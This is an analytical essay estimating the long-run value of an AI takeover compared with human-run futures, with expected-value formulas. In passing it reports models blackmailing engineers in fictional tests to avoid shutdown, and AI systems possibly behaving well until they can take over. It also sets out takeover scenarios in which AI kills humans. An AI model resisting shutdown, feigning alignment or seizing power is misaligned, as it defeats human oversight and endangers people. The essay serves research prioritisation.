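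Even a conscious AI could create an almost worthless future if value is fragile, meaning that a slightly wrong goal, pursued hard enough, eliminates nearly everything of value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of minds that have lost only their capacity for boredom and replay one perfect experience forever. The more general argument is that a powerful optimiser goes to extremes, where two goals that agree across familiar situations can recommend completely different things.

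In his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this argument has no obvious limit. Some of his friends would accept endlessly repeated bliss, or a life of perfect experiences inside a machine, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree about most everyday matters with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life to prevent suffering.

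If Carlsmith is right, fragility lowers the value of both human-run futures and AI takeover. It makes takeover relatively worse only if humans would converge on similar values after reflection and AI systems would arrive at different ones. Carlsmith calls convergence among humans a strong and convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence, though he thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

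Soares expects a gap because he traces human kindness to a collection of accidents, such as ancestors who needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts, and he doubts that AI training would reproduce them. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* objected that this assumes the point in dispute, that other processes rarely lead to kindness. A long list of causes of human kindness doesn't establish how many other ways it could arise.

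### A modest share of human control

Greenblatt has estimated the value of AI control against two baselines. The first is a future that he controls himself, guided by the values he would hold after idealised reflection. He guessed that general human control would achieve about two thirds of that future's value, and AI control about a ninth. The second baseline is human control, and he thought that AI systems that take over would achieve 10–30% of its value. The two estimates are consistent, because a ninth divided by two thirds is a sixth, or about 17%.

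To put his estimates on the 0 to 1 scale, we also need a value for the human-run future. If it averages 0.10, as in the running example, then 10–30% of it is 0.01 to 0.03. But if a future under Greenblatt's own control would be close to the best feasible one, his first estimate implies about 0.67 for human control and 0.11 for takeover. His value for a takeover would then be higher than the running example's value for human control, even though he thinks a takeover loses five sixths of what humans would achieve. Copying 0.11 into the example without changing the other values would therefore badly misrepresent his view.

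Greenblatt expects humans to do better because he thinks careful, altruistic reflection will guide more than half of the computing that a human-run civilisation does across the galaxies. Very rich people already spend a fair share of their money on altruism, and much of the rest goes on status goods such as scarce land, which don't use up galaxies. People who never reflect much probably won't care what happens to distant stars, which leaves those stars to people who do. He would also be fairly happy with aliens in charge, which he values at 50–90% as much as human control, partly because they would have evolved in a position similar to ours.

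Perhaps half of the value he sees in a takeover comes from acausal trade, in which civilisations that can never communicate each do some of what the other wants because each predicts the other will do the same. An AI with no interest in happiness might fill a few galaxies with happy beings if it expected a kinder civilisation elsewhere to make something it wanted in return. Readers who find this too speculative could cut the 10–30% range by up to half, but the estimate of a ninth needs no such cut because it already excludes trade.

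Greenblatt said he was incredibly unconfident in his guesses. He had spent about one working day on the question, and he thought all the people whose judgment he would defer to had spent less than three years of full-time work on it combined. His numbers are among the most specific anyone has offered, but a funder who uses them is relying on very little research.

### Not clearly worse than human control

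Barnett gets a higher value by asking what a total utilitarian should think. Total utilitarians add up wellbeing, or satisfied preferences, no matter who has them, so they have no basic reason to care whether the beings who fill the universe share human aims. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he concludes that alignment work is plausibly about neutral from this standpoint and could be good or bad.

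AI systems learn largely from human data, so Barnett expects them to pick up human ideas about what matters, even if their preferences don't match ours exactly. Even an AI with a strange goal could have good experiences. He sees no more moral worth in a person's desire for a luxury watch than in an AI's desire for a paperclip, but satisfying either desire could feel good.

Barnett also thinks humans are poor utilitarians. Few people want to create happy beings for their own sake, and most would rather preserve wild land than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. He expects people to use aligned AI mostly to increase their own consumption. A small population of very rich humans might then enjoy less total wellbeing than a vast population of AI systems that each consume less.

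Greenblatt replied that the value in either future would come mainly from people or AI systems who deliberately set out to create it. A mind designed to have a wonderful life could get far more wellbeing from each unit of computing than a mind that happens to enjoy its work. If it gets 1,000 times as much, a civilisation that spends 1% of its computing on such minds and 99% on industry would get about 91% of its value from the 1%. Which future is better would then depend mainly on whether humans or AI systems would be more likely to set that 1% aside, and hardly at all on by-products of the economy.

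Barnett answered that pleasure is worth the same whether the motive for producing it is selfish or altruistic, so an AI that gives itself an extremely good experience adds as much value as one that gives the experience to somebody else. Greenblatt responded that ten billion selfish people are too few to make much use of galaxies. He also doubted that current training would produce AI systems that want good experiences for themselves rather than certain outcomes in the world. His reply would be much weaker against AI systems that enjoy their lives and want to make as many copies of themselves as possible.

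Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended human control with a toy model containing a million possible sets of values, all built from human moral concepts. Humanity holds a thousand of them, including utilitarianism, and gives each equal weight, so utilitarianism gets a thousandth of the future. An AI that picks its values at random from the million gives utilitarianism only a millionth on average, so human control comes out a thousand times better. The number of sets the AI picks doesn't change this average, because picking more makes utilitarianism likelier to be among them but reduces its weight by the same factor.

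Most of that gap depends on the AI choosing at random, which a system that learns from human data wouldn't do. Barnett objected that Shah's reasoning also seems to count against our own descendants, since new generations of humans bring new values. Utilitarianism, for example, barely existed 500 years ago. Shah replied that he would worry if future people came to glorify war and slavery, but that he shares much more background with them than with an unaligned AI.

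Another argument for alignment doesn't depend on humans having better values than AI. People who keep control could decide later to hand the universe to AI, whereas a takeover may be impossible to reverse. This is Christiano's basic reason for preferring aligned AI even to an AI that would probably be a good successor. Barnett replies that keeping the option open helps only if humanity would use it well, and he sees no impartial reason to privilege human judgment about that.

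When Greenblatt asked him for numbers, Barnett valued unaligned AI built tomorrow at 15% of aligned AI built tomorrow, well inside Greenblatt's range. But he based this on his own values, which give a lot of weight to people alive today and their communities, rather than on total utilitarianism. His utilitarian argument suggests a state value of around 0.10 in the running example, the same as for human control. At that value, preventing a takeover would still save lives but would not improve the long-run future.

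### Below zero

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, is very uncertain but thinks the expected value of a misaligned AI controlling the universe is negative. Dai gives some weight to suffering-focused ethics, which prioritizes preventing misery over creating happiness, and to the possibility that the worst use of a given amount of computing is much worse than the best use is good.

That asymmetry could easily change whether an AI's future has positive or negative value. Greenblatt thinks the best and worst uses of resources are roughly balanced, but suggests that the worst might be five times as bad as the best is good. At that ratio, if an AI devoted 3% of its resources to the best use, 1% to the worst and the rest to nothing of value, its future would be worth 0.03 − 0.05, or −0.02.

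An AI could cause suffering on that scale without being cruel. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, who study risks of astronomical suffering, note that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and might be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that builds huge numbers of worker agents might give them something like pain if that made them more useful. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to live with one another, but an AI without rivals might have no such reason to care how its workers feel. The amount of suffering would depend heavily on how simple a mind can be and still suffer.

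Greenblatt thinks such incidental suffering would be far less intense, for a given amount of computing, than the best experiences someone could deliberately create. He therefore expects most of an AI's universe to be worth about nothing, with some chance that part of it is good. He gives little weight to painful by-products here, as he does to pleasant ones in his reply to Barnett. Someone who gives more weight to the pleasant ones should also take the painful ones more seriously.

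Dai's other worry is that acausal interactions could include threats and manipulation as well as trade. An unaligned AI might compete with kinder civilisations to manipulate vulnerable AI systems elsewhere. If most of our civilisation's influence works this way, the damage could far outweigh any good the AI did nearby. Greenblatt thinks extortion probably affects less than 5% of usable resources, while gains from trade might be worth about 10% of the value of our universe, though he is extremely uncertain about both. It would be inconsistent to count the trade as a benefit of takeover but dismiss the threats as too speculative. A funder who ignores acausal interactions should drop this part of Dai's case and about half of the value Greenblatt assigns to a takeover.

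### Whether humans survive

The number of people an AI takeover kills doesn't determine its long-run value. One AI might kill everyone on Earth and then fill the galaxies with beings who live wonderful lives. Another might leave eight billion people in comfort on Earth and turn everything else into valueless molecular patterns. The first takeover would be a terrible crime, and anyone who cares about people alive today has strong reason to prevent it. But counted across billions of galaxies, its outcome would be much more valuable than the second.

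MacAskill relied on this distinction in May 2026 when he replied to Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), which had noted a shift towards risks such as extreme concentration of power. He wrote that humans survive in most worlds where AI disempowers them, and that the AI settles space in essentially all of those worlds. He put the chance that disempowered humans would survive beyond 2100 at over 50%, and perhaps 80%.

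His main argument is that keeping us alive takes very few resources. By his estimate, all of current civilisation needs about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and the species could survive on a small fraction of that. An AI could also take power without killing everyone. Humans would therefore survive if a few AI systems had even a slight wish to preserve some of us. That wish could come from concern, nostalgia, an earlier promise, a trade with other civilisations or an interest in running experiments on us.

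Tristan Katz, commenting on Hutchinson's post, asked whether "most worlds" meant the most likely worlds, since he finds the arguments that disempowerment would lead to extinction quite compelling. *But why would the AI kill us?* lists some possible motives. An AI might kill humans to avoid leaving clever opponents behind, for instance, or to stop them from building a rival AI. MacAskill's resource argument doesn't address these motives, because they concern the danger of leaving humans alive rather than the resources needed to feed them.

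In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AI takes over, and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. Most of the extinction risk, 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion that wrecks the planet as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. He adds about 4 points for AI systems that want to kill or remake people, and about 5 for killing that helps them seize or keep power.

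Sparing humans would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and require less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to spare humans, and about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. A slight motive might not be enough if the AI is very impatient, if competing AI systems can't accept any delay, or if nobody gets around to such a minor task. These figures give roughly a 70% chance that slight motives exist and are enough.

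A reader of the notes put the chance that AI systems would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%. He thought that teaching an AI to care about humans in a way that survives superintelligence would require most of alignment to go right, and that a takeover probably wouldn't happen in that case. Linchuan Zhang, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, found a death rate such as 35% implausible and expected either under 5% or over 95%. That is compatible with Greenblatt's figures, because his 35% for takeovers without extinction is an average. A two-thirds chance that 2% of people die and a one-third chance that 98% die would average 34%.

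Survival is some evidence of what an AI values, but perhaps not much. The same sceptical reader imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 for each star it keeps. It would give up to eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, then keep every other star for itself. If it used those stars for nothing worthwhile, the state value would be close to zero even though everyone had survived. Survival could also be worse than death, for example if the AI kept people only for experiments.

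Greenblatt says that moving his estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover between 10% and 90% shouldn't change most people's actions much, because the AI would still do much worse things with the universe than humans would. This conclusion depends on how he values the long-run future. For someone who accepts Barnett's utilitarian argument, the deaths are the main reason to prevent a takeover, so the difference is very important.

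### Evidence from training

Experiments on current models give some evidence about whether the values developers train into an AI carry over to new situations. Earlier tests had shown that systems from several developers would sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) then experimented on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

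Training directly on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that this also makes the test less useful, because a model can stop misbehaving in the situations developers check without becoming safer elsewhere. In the more successful experiments, the model practised giving advice and then behaved better when it faced a choice itself. This is some evidence that training can teach more than a list of forbidden acts.

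Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging overall assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that its audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that the researchers didn't test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

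These results are better evidence about the probability of takeover than about its value. A test can measure how often a model resorts to blackmail, but not what the model would do with the resources of a galaxy. No experiment has given a model a real opportunity to take over the world, and a system capable of doing so might recognise a test and behave well until it no longer needed to. The selection effect also remains, because if training works on most systems, the one that takes over is likely to be an exception.

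Partial success could raise or lower the state value. An AI that keeps some concern for others might leave room for happy lives, or it might misunderstand what is good for minds that can suffer and create many of them. An AI that learned good behaviour only in narrow contexts might have almost any goal outside them. The experiments don't show which effect is more likely, so they give little reason to change the running example's 0.01.

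## What narrow human control and flawed alignment are worth

The running example values narrow human control at 0.025 and an AI takeover at 0.01. Many people would accept that order without much thought, because a human ruler would at least want recognisably human things. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) leans towards the opposite order. He expects the average AI to have better values than the average person, and thinks someone willing to use AI to seize the world could be especially bad.

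### Human rulers and AI rulers

Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it. People still often gain from selfishness during their own lives, because nobody can read their thoughts or watch them all day. AI systems learn from text full of selfishness and malice, but developers then reward them for appearing kind and helpful, and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. Davidson considered the systems of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than people. But he admits that developers may accidentally reward superhuman systems for exaggerating how well they did a job.

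Some commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* at LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, doubted that good behaviour in training reveals much about an AI's values. They argued that a capable system with quite different aims would have a reason to act kindly until it could take over, so training would reward it as much as a kind one. Another commenter answered that if someone plays a role in every relevant situation, the role is who they are. But, as noted earlier, no experiment has tested how a system behaves when it could actually take over.

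However, the selection effect described earlier means we should compare the AIs and people who would seize power, not the average AI and the average person. Davidson illustrates this with two bell curves, one for AIs and one for humans, on a scale from bad values to good ones. The AI curve peaks nearer the good end, but it is also wider, because we know roughly what people like (love, games, friendship) and much less about what future AIs will want. A vertical line marks how bad a ruler's values must be for them to seize power. The AI curve stretches further on the bad side of that line, so the average AI that seizes power has worse values than the average human who does.

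Suppose, for example, that people's scores are spread evenly from 30 to 70 out of 100, and AI systems' scores evenly from 10 to 100. The average AI system scores 55 and the average person 50. If only those who score under 40 would seize power, the AI systems that would seize it average 25 and the people 35.

Davidson adds that this line is not quite the right way to think about the problem, because whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and less on what they want in the long run. Someone with very good aims but no such scruples also has a reason to take over, since power would help them achieve those aims. An AI takeover is therefore strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good aims.

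In the example, the AI systems that seized power would still average 55 and the humans 50 if scruples were unrelated to scores. Both groups would average 45 if bad aims explained a third of each group's seizures and a lack of scruples alone explained the rest. The graph can therefore support either ranking, depending on how strongly good aims correlate with respect for other people's power.

Davidson suspects that the people most likely to seize control of the world are self-obsessed and have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation). They might also be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with strange aims would have no interest in cruelty for its own sake. One commenter listed other reasons people hurt each other, including religious dogma, envy and ideas of justice. But Davidson also notes that many tyrants do terrible things to gain or keep power, and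 a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less need to.

Davidson also thinks that humans being less competent than AI is a very big deal. A human ruler might mishandle threats from other civilisations or allow a technology that destroys everything, while an AI able to seize the world would probably be smart enough to avoid such mistakes. But he concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Under narrow human control the ruler has powerful AI by definition, so the size of this disadvantage depends on whether they listen to it.

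### What the replies change

Several replies defended human rulers. One commenter argued that all but the worst human takeovers would be easier to recover from, because human rulers can die or change their minds. Another pointed out that a ruler could ask a superintelligent AI how to stay in power, perhaps by becoming immortal. The timing rule partly settles this, because a regime that later collapses doesn't count as narrow human control. But the chance that a permanent ruler will change their mind raises the state value.

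A more important reply is that power-hungry people can have terrible aims for those around them, but few have strong preferences about other galaxies. One commenter imagined a universe that is mostly pretty good, worse within easy reach of the dictator, and bad in the places the dictator watches directly. Someone else objected that a dictator who wanted to live as long as possible would send out probes to turn all reachable matter into stored energy, leaving nothing for anyone else. If value grows with the number of galaxies put to good use, the state value depends far more on which of them is right than on how the ruler treats people on Earth.

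Doubts about AI's goals also weaken Davidson's case. He thinks AI will care about things humans can recognise, because the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AI pick up. A commenter replied that trained networks often learn goals their designers never intended. Another responded that this is mainly evidence about whether AI adopts the goals we give it, not about whether humans can understand its goals. The first commenter accepted the criticism and admitted that researchers can usually describe such goals in human terms, as when a network meant to identify tumours learns to identify rulers instead. But they expected this to become harder with more complex systems. A goal can also be understandable without being valuable, since a universe devoted to identifying rulers would be worthless.

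Davidson's own largest reservation is about future training. He expects developers to increasingly train AI on tasks such as programming and research, graded by automatic tests. That rewards productivity rather than kindness, and might produce systems driven to make progress every minute, or averse to clocks that show they are running late. He thinks such systems could waste large parts of the future. He still expects them to create a lot of value, because developers would also give them some training in kindness. He suggests having AI programmers practise in virtual companies with colleagues and customers.

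One commenter also questioned whether the average takeover is the relevant one for people deciding whether to work on alignment. Alignment work makes a difference in worlds where developers barely succeed or barely fail, and an AI that developers almost aligned is more likely to have kept some human values.

Davidson's argument ranks takeover above narrow human control but doesn't give either a number. Anyone who agrees with him and values takeover at 0.01 should value narrow human control at less than 0.01. Someone who trusts his picture of AI more than his picture of dictators could keep narrow control at 0.025 and raise takeover above it. We can't tell from the ranking alone which number to change. The running example keeps both of its values because the replies give enough reason to doubt the ranking.

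### How aligned AI could still produce a poor future

Under flawed alignment, nobody seizes power, and AI does what broad human institutions want. Soares's estimate of a near-100% chance of Strong Utopia, described earlier, assumes that humans aim superintelligence at the right goals. An AI aligned in the more ordinary sense of doing what institutions want could still carry out a parliament's mistaken plan for space. Better alignment techniques would make the AI follow that plan more faithfully but would not correct the plan.

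Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single moral error could be enough to lose most of the future's value, even if everyone was content with the result. They point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with serious moral flaws, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims did not recognise these as wrong.

The treatment of digital minds is one possible source of error. They may eventually outnumber biological beings by a vast margin. If people own them as they own software, most minds could be far worse off than they might have been. Giving them full voting rights might also be a mistake, because their numbers could grow so quickly that they would soon control society. That would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.

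Population size is just as hard to get right. If the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, a small society of extremely happy people could achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value. Critical-level views count only the wellbeing above some minimum and subtract the shortfall of anyone below it. On such a view, a huge population of happy but very short-lived beings could be worse than having no population at all.

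Errors in dividing space could be permanent, because the first wave of settlement may claim nearly all the resources that can ever be reached. If the first to arrive are allowed to keep what they find, a few aggressive groups could end up with most of the galaxies. An equal division would avoid that but might give many galaxies to people who waste them. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of space untouched, which other people would consider the greatest waste.

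To show how such errors combine, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Four factors at 0.9 and one at 0.05 average 0.73, but their product is only 0.033. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. They take the best feasible future in this model to be the one at the 99.9th percentile, which is worth about 0.48.

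Dividing by 0.48 puts these results on the scale used here. The future's expected value is about 6.5% of the value of the best feasible future, and half of all futures are worth less than 2% of that best value. About 1.6% of futures reach half of it, the threshold for a mostly-great future.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent, which may be false. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably think carefully about population too. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected future would be worth about 17% of the best, and 13% of futures would be mostly great. If value were the average of the factors rather than their product, the expected future would be worth more than half of the best. The model illustrates how one flaw could ruin a future, but it isn't evidence that value really is the product of these factors.

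### Moral views that are easy or hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if many different futures come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if very few do. Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on such a view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling the others wouldn't be enough either, because the best use of a galaxy may be many times better than a merely good use.

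A view with an upper limit on value may be easygoing, since a modest civilisation could get close to the limit, but this depends largely on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains countless alien civilisations, our contribution is such a small part of the total that extra resources still add value almost in proportion. If it applies only to the difference our civilisation makes, we have to decide how to count good and bad things.

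One method totals the goods and the bads separately and limits each total. Suppose the limits are 1 and −1, a happy society around one star scores 0.5, and an equal amount of misery scores −0.5. A civilisation that fills the reachable universe with happiness, except for one star system of misery, then scores at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The other method subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the limit. This is easygoing, because a large enough surplus of goods outweighs the bads. But it implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equal happiness would be as good as extinction, and that adding one happy society around a single star would make that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe, and conclude that the truly easygoing views are few and implausible.

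I don't think counting the kinds of view settles the matter, and a reader could reasonably

 give the easygoing views more weight, because they fit what most people feel about wonderful but modest futures. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's own illustrations, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a view without limits and 0.8 on each of two limited views. Someone who finds all three equally likely, and simply averages the numbers, gets about 0.53.

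Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this average assumes the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under the averaging rule, that discovery should have cut the weight of the unlimited view by a factor of more than a billion in any choice with stakes of a known size, which seems absurd. They prefer methods that give the unlimited view more influence, but admit that comparing stakes across views is very difficult.

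### Whether people would come to agree

Even if few possible futures are good, reaching one isn't necessarily hard if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) therefore asks whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about.

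People with very different beliefs agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who cares only about pleasure might then choose endless bliss, while someone who cares about achievement would regard that life as empty. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more.

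Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and let each person explore the results of millions of years of thought. But many people wouldn't want to act on those results. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask how to achieve their aims rather than whether those aims are wrong.

Once people have all the comforts they want, even a weak wish to do good might determine how they spend the rest of their wealth. Forethought accepts part of this more hopeful argument, but notes that some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied. A person might want a thousand more copies of themselves, or a larger galactic monument than a rival's. Billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of the $800 billion that their $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% return.

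The nature of morality makes agreement doubtful too. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may seem so strange to most people that few would act on them. If there are none, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even people who all want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which kinds of mind and experience produce the most of it.

### What trade could add

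Groups with different values may not need to agree fully if they can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take every other galaxy, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

Compromise can also be better than a contest. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, one group wants to end the suffering of wild animals and another wants to preserve nature. If they fight for control with equal odds, each can expect 50% of what total victory would give it. If they compromise by removing the animals whose loss the second group minds least, each might get about 60% for certain.

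Trade works less well between groups that all want ever more resources. If each wants every galaxy for a different purpose, neither gains much from a swap unless one use of a galaxy can satisfy both. People with the right values might also start with a small share of the resources. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, altruists would make up about one in a hundred of the people who want ever more resources. If they got a hundredth of the galaxies and everyone else wasted theirs, the future would be worth at most 0.01.

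Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of trade that could achieve much more. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, and doesn't value simulations of anyone else. If they act separately, they fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies that are each worth a thousandth as much to them as a galaxy of their own simulations, a thousandfold gain overall.

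A single ruler has nobody to make this deal with. In a fuller version of the model, a ruler with $100 trillion spends $400 on ordinary needs, nothing on happy civilisations and the rest on self-simulations. Ten billion people who share the same wealth equally also spend nothing on happy civilisations if they can't coordinate, but spend $99 trillion on them if they can. The deal needs at least five billion people because each person values self-simulations five billion times as much as happy civilisations.

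This is a good reason to value broad control above narrow control, but it depends on what people want. A ruler who has satisfied all their selfish wishes might spend more on shared goods than ten billion people who each have to satisfy their own first. People who always give away a fixed share of their income wouldn't respond to the deal.

Each participant would also like the others to pay. According to the paper, voluntary contracts probably can't solve this, since people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good and so avoid paying. The paper argues for taxes, which require a government. The goods that people agree on could also be worthless or harmful, such as vast empty nature reserves or excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

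A majority could also forbid what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to current bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who cares only about pleasure might see as forbidding the best experiences available.

### How threats could cancel the gains

Groups that can trade can also threaten each other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob loses whether he complies or refuses. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

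Threats that people do carry out could do much more harm. MacAskill estimates in draft work that, given our moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. Suppose flawed alignment would be worth 0.05 without threats, and value grows in proportion to resources. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit did five times as much harm as the good it could have done in its best use, the harm would cancel the entire 0.05.

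Forethought says little has been published about threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely. The size of the risk is therefore very uncertain, but a future with many independent powers clearly has to prevent threats as well as allow trade.

### The case for a much higher value

Greenblatt is far more optimistic. He guesses that general human control would lose only about a third of the value of a future under his own control, because he expects that the people who want to use distant galaxies will mostly be those who reflect carefully. He also thinks that his own values after reflection would resemble those of many others, and that small differences wouldn't reduce the future's value much.

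*Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to doubt both parts of this argument. People could, without much reflection, want galaxies as collector's items or for copies of themselves, and small differences in how a galaxy is used could lose a lot of value if only a few uses come close to the best. The evidence from billionaires supports these doubts only weakly, because what people do with mansions and foundations today may not predict what they would do with galaxies.

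Some of the gap comes from the baseline, because the earlier figure of 0.67 for human control assumes that Greenblatt's own rule would be close to the best feasible future. If his rule were worth only 0.15, human control would be worth two thirds of that, or 0.10, which is the average for human-run futures in the running example.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would be less than 1% as valuable as it could be. He raised this estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after further analysis.

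Both estimates include near-best futures, so neither measures the value of flawed alignment alone. If broad human control is worth 0.67 overall, and a third of those futures are near-best and worth 0.95, the others average about 0.53. At the low end of MacAskill's range, the chance of a near-best future would have to fall as well. In the running example, a near-best future has a 1 in 16 chance if humans keep control, and that alone contributes 0.059 to the overall value.

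### Ranges for the two states

The values below illustrate what different beliefs imply. The choices of row for narrow human control and flawed alignment aren't independent, because many of the beliefs affect both. Someone who values flawed alignment highly because they think modest, happy futures are nearly as good as the best should also assign a higher value to a dictator who lets people live well. So should someone who expects reflection to lead almost everyone to the same values. Forethought found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future. But optimism based on trade is no reason to raise the value of narrow control, since a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values.

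| State | Level | Value | What one must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow human control | Low | −0.05 | The ruler puts 5% of resources to their best use and 2% into cruelty, which does five times as much harm per unit as the best use does good. |
| Narrow human control | Middle | 0.025 | The ruler has one chance in 20 of reflecting well and creating a future worth 0.5. Otherwise the future is worth about nothing. |
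| Narrow human control | High | 0.5 | Most rulers would reflect, reach similar good values and act on them, or modest happy futures are worth about half as much as the best. |
| Flawed alignment | Low | 0 | People achieve 5% of what is possible, but carrying out threats takes 1% of resources and cancels the gain. |
| Flawed alignment | Middle | 0.05 | People prevent most threats and fund some shared goods, but moral errors forfeit about 95% of the possible value. |
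| Flawed alignment | High | 0.5 | Most people who want distant galaxies reflect carefully and reach similar values, or modest happy futures are worth about half as much as the best. |

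## Computing what each kind of work is worth

A project is worth the change it makes to the sum of each outcome's probability times its value. Most projects change only one or two inputs, so a few short formulas can replace the full sum and make it easier to see which judgments matter.

### The formulas

Let *x* be the probability of non-AI extinction, which has a value of 0. Let *t* be the probability of an AI takeover given that no such extinction happens first, and let *v* be the takeover's value. *W* is the average value of the states in which humans keep control, weighted by how likely each one is. If humanity escapes non-AI extinction, the future has an expected value of

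V = t × v + (1 − t) × W

Extinction adds nothing to the total, so the expected value of the future as a whole is

EV(future) = (1 − x) × V

In what follows, a point means 0.01, which is one percentage point of probability or one hundredth of the value scale.

Lowering the probability of non-AI extinction by one percentage point gains 0.01 × V. The multiplier is V rather than W because preventing a pandemic doesn't guarantee a future that humans run. AI systems may still take over some of the worlds saved, and those worlds are then worth only *v*.

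Lowering the probability of takeover by one percentage point moves that probability from an outcome worth *v* to outcomes worth *W* on average. This makes a difference only if humanity hasn't already died out, so the gain is 0.01 × (1 − *x*) × (*W* − *v*). The formula assumes that preventing takeovers leaves the relative probabilities of the human-run futures unchanged, which may well be wrong.

Trajectory work can raise the value of a state. For each point of increase, the gain is 0.01 times the overall probability of that state. Trajectory work can also move probability from one human-run state to a better one, and the gain is the probability moved times the difference in value between the two states.

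Each formula is exact for a change of any size if nothing else changes. When two changes happen together, one can raise or lower the value of the other. For example, successful alignment work raises V, which makes pandemic prevention more valuable, while work that improves what an AI would do after a takeover makes alignment work less valuable.

### A worked example

The table uses illustrative numbers, not estimates. They are rounder and more optimistic than those in the running example, with human-run futures worth about 0.21 on average rather than 0.10. The probability of non-AI extinction is 2%, and the other probabilities assume it doesn't happen.

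| Outcome state | Probability given no non-AI extinction | State value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 20% | v | 0.20 × v |
| Narrow human control | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Flawed alignment | 60% | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Near-best future | 10% | 1 | 0.100 |

The three human-run states contribute 0.165. Dividing by their combined probability of 80% gives a W of 0.206. If a takeover is worth nothing, V is also 0.165, and one percentage point of extinction prevention adds 0.01 × 0.165 = 0.00165. One percentage point of alignment adds 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.206 = 0.00202.

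The next table repeats the calculation for a takeover worth 0.10, the same as flawed alignment.

| Change of one point | Gain if v = 0 | Gain if v = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the probability of non-AI extinction | 0.00165 | 0.00185 |
| Lower the probability of takeover | 0.00202 | 0.00104 |
| Raise the value of takeover | 0.00196 | 0.00196 |
| Raise the value of narrow human control | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
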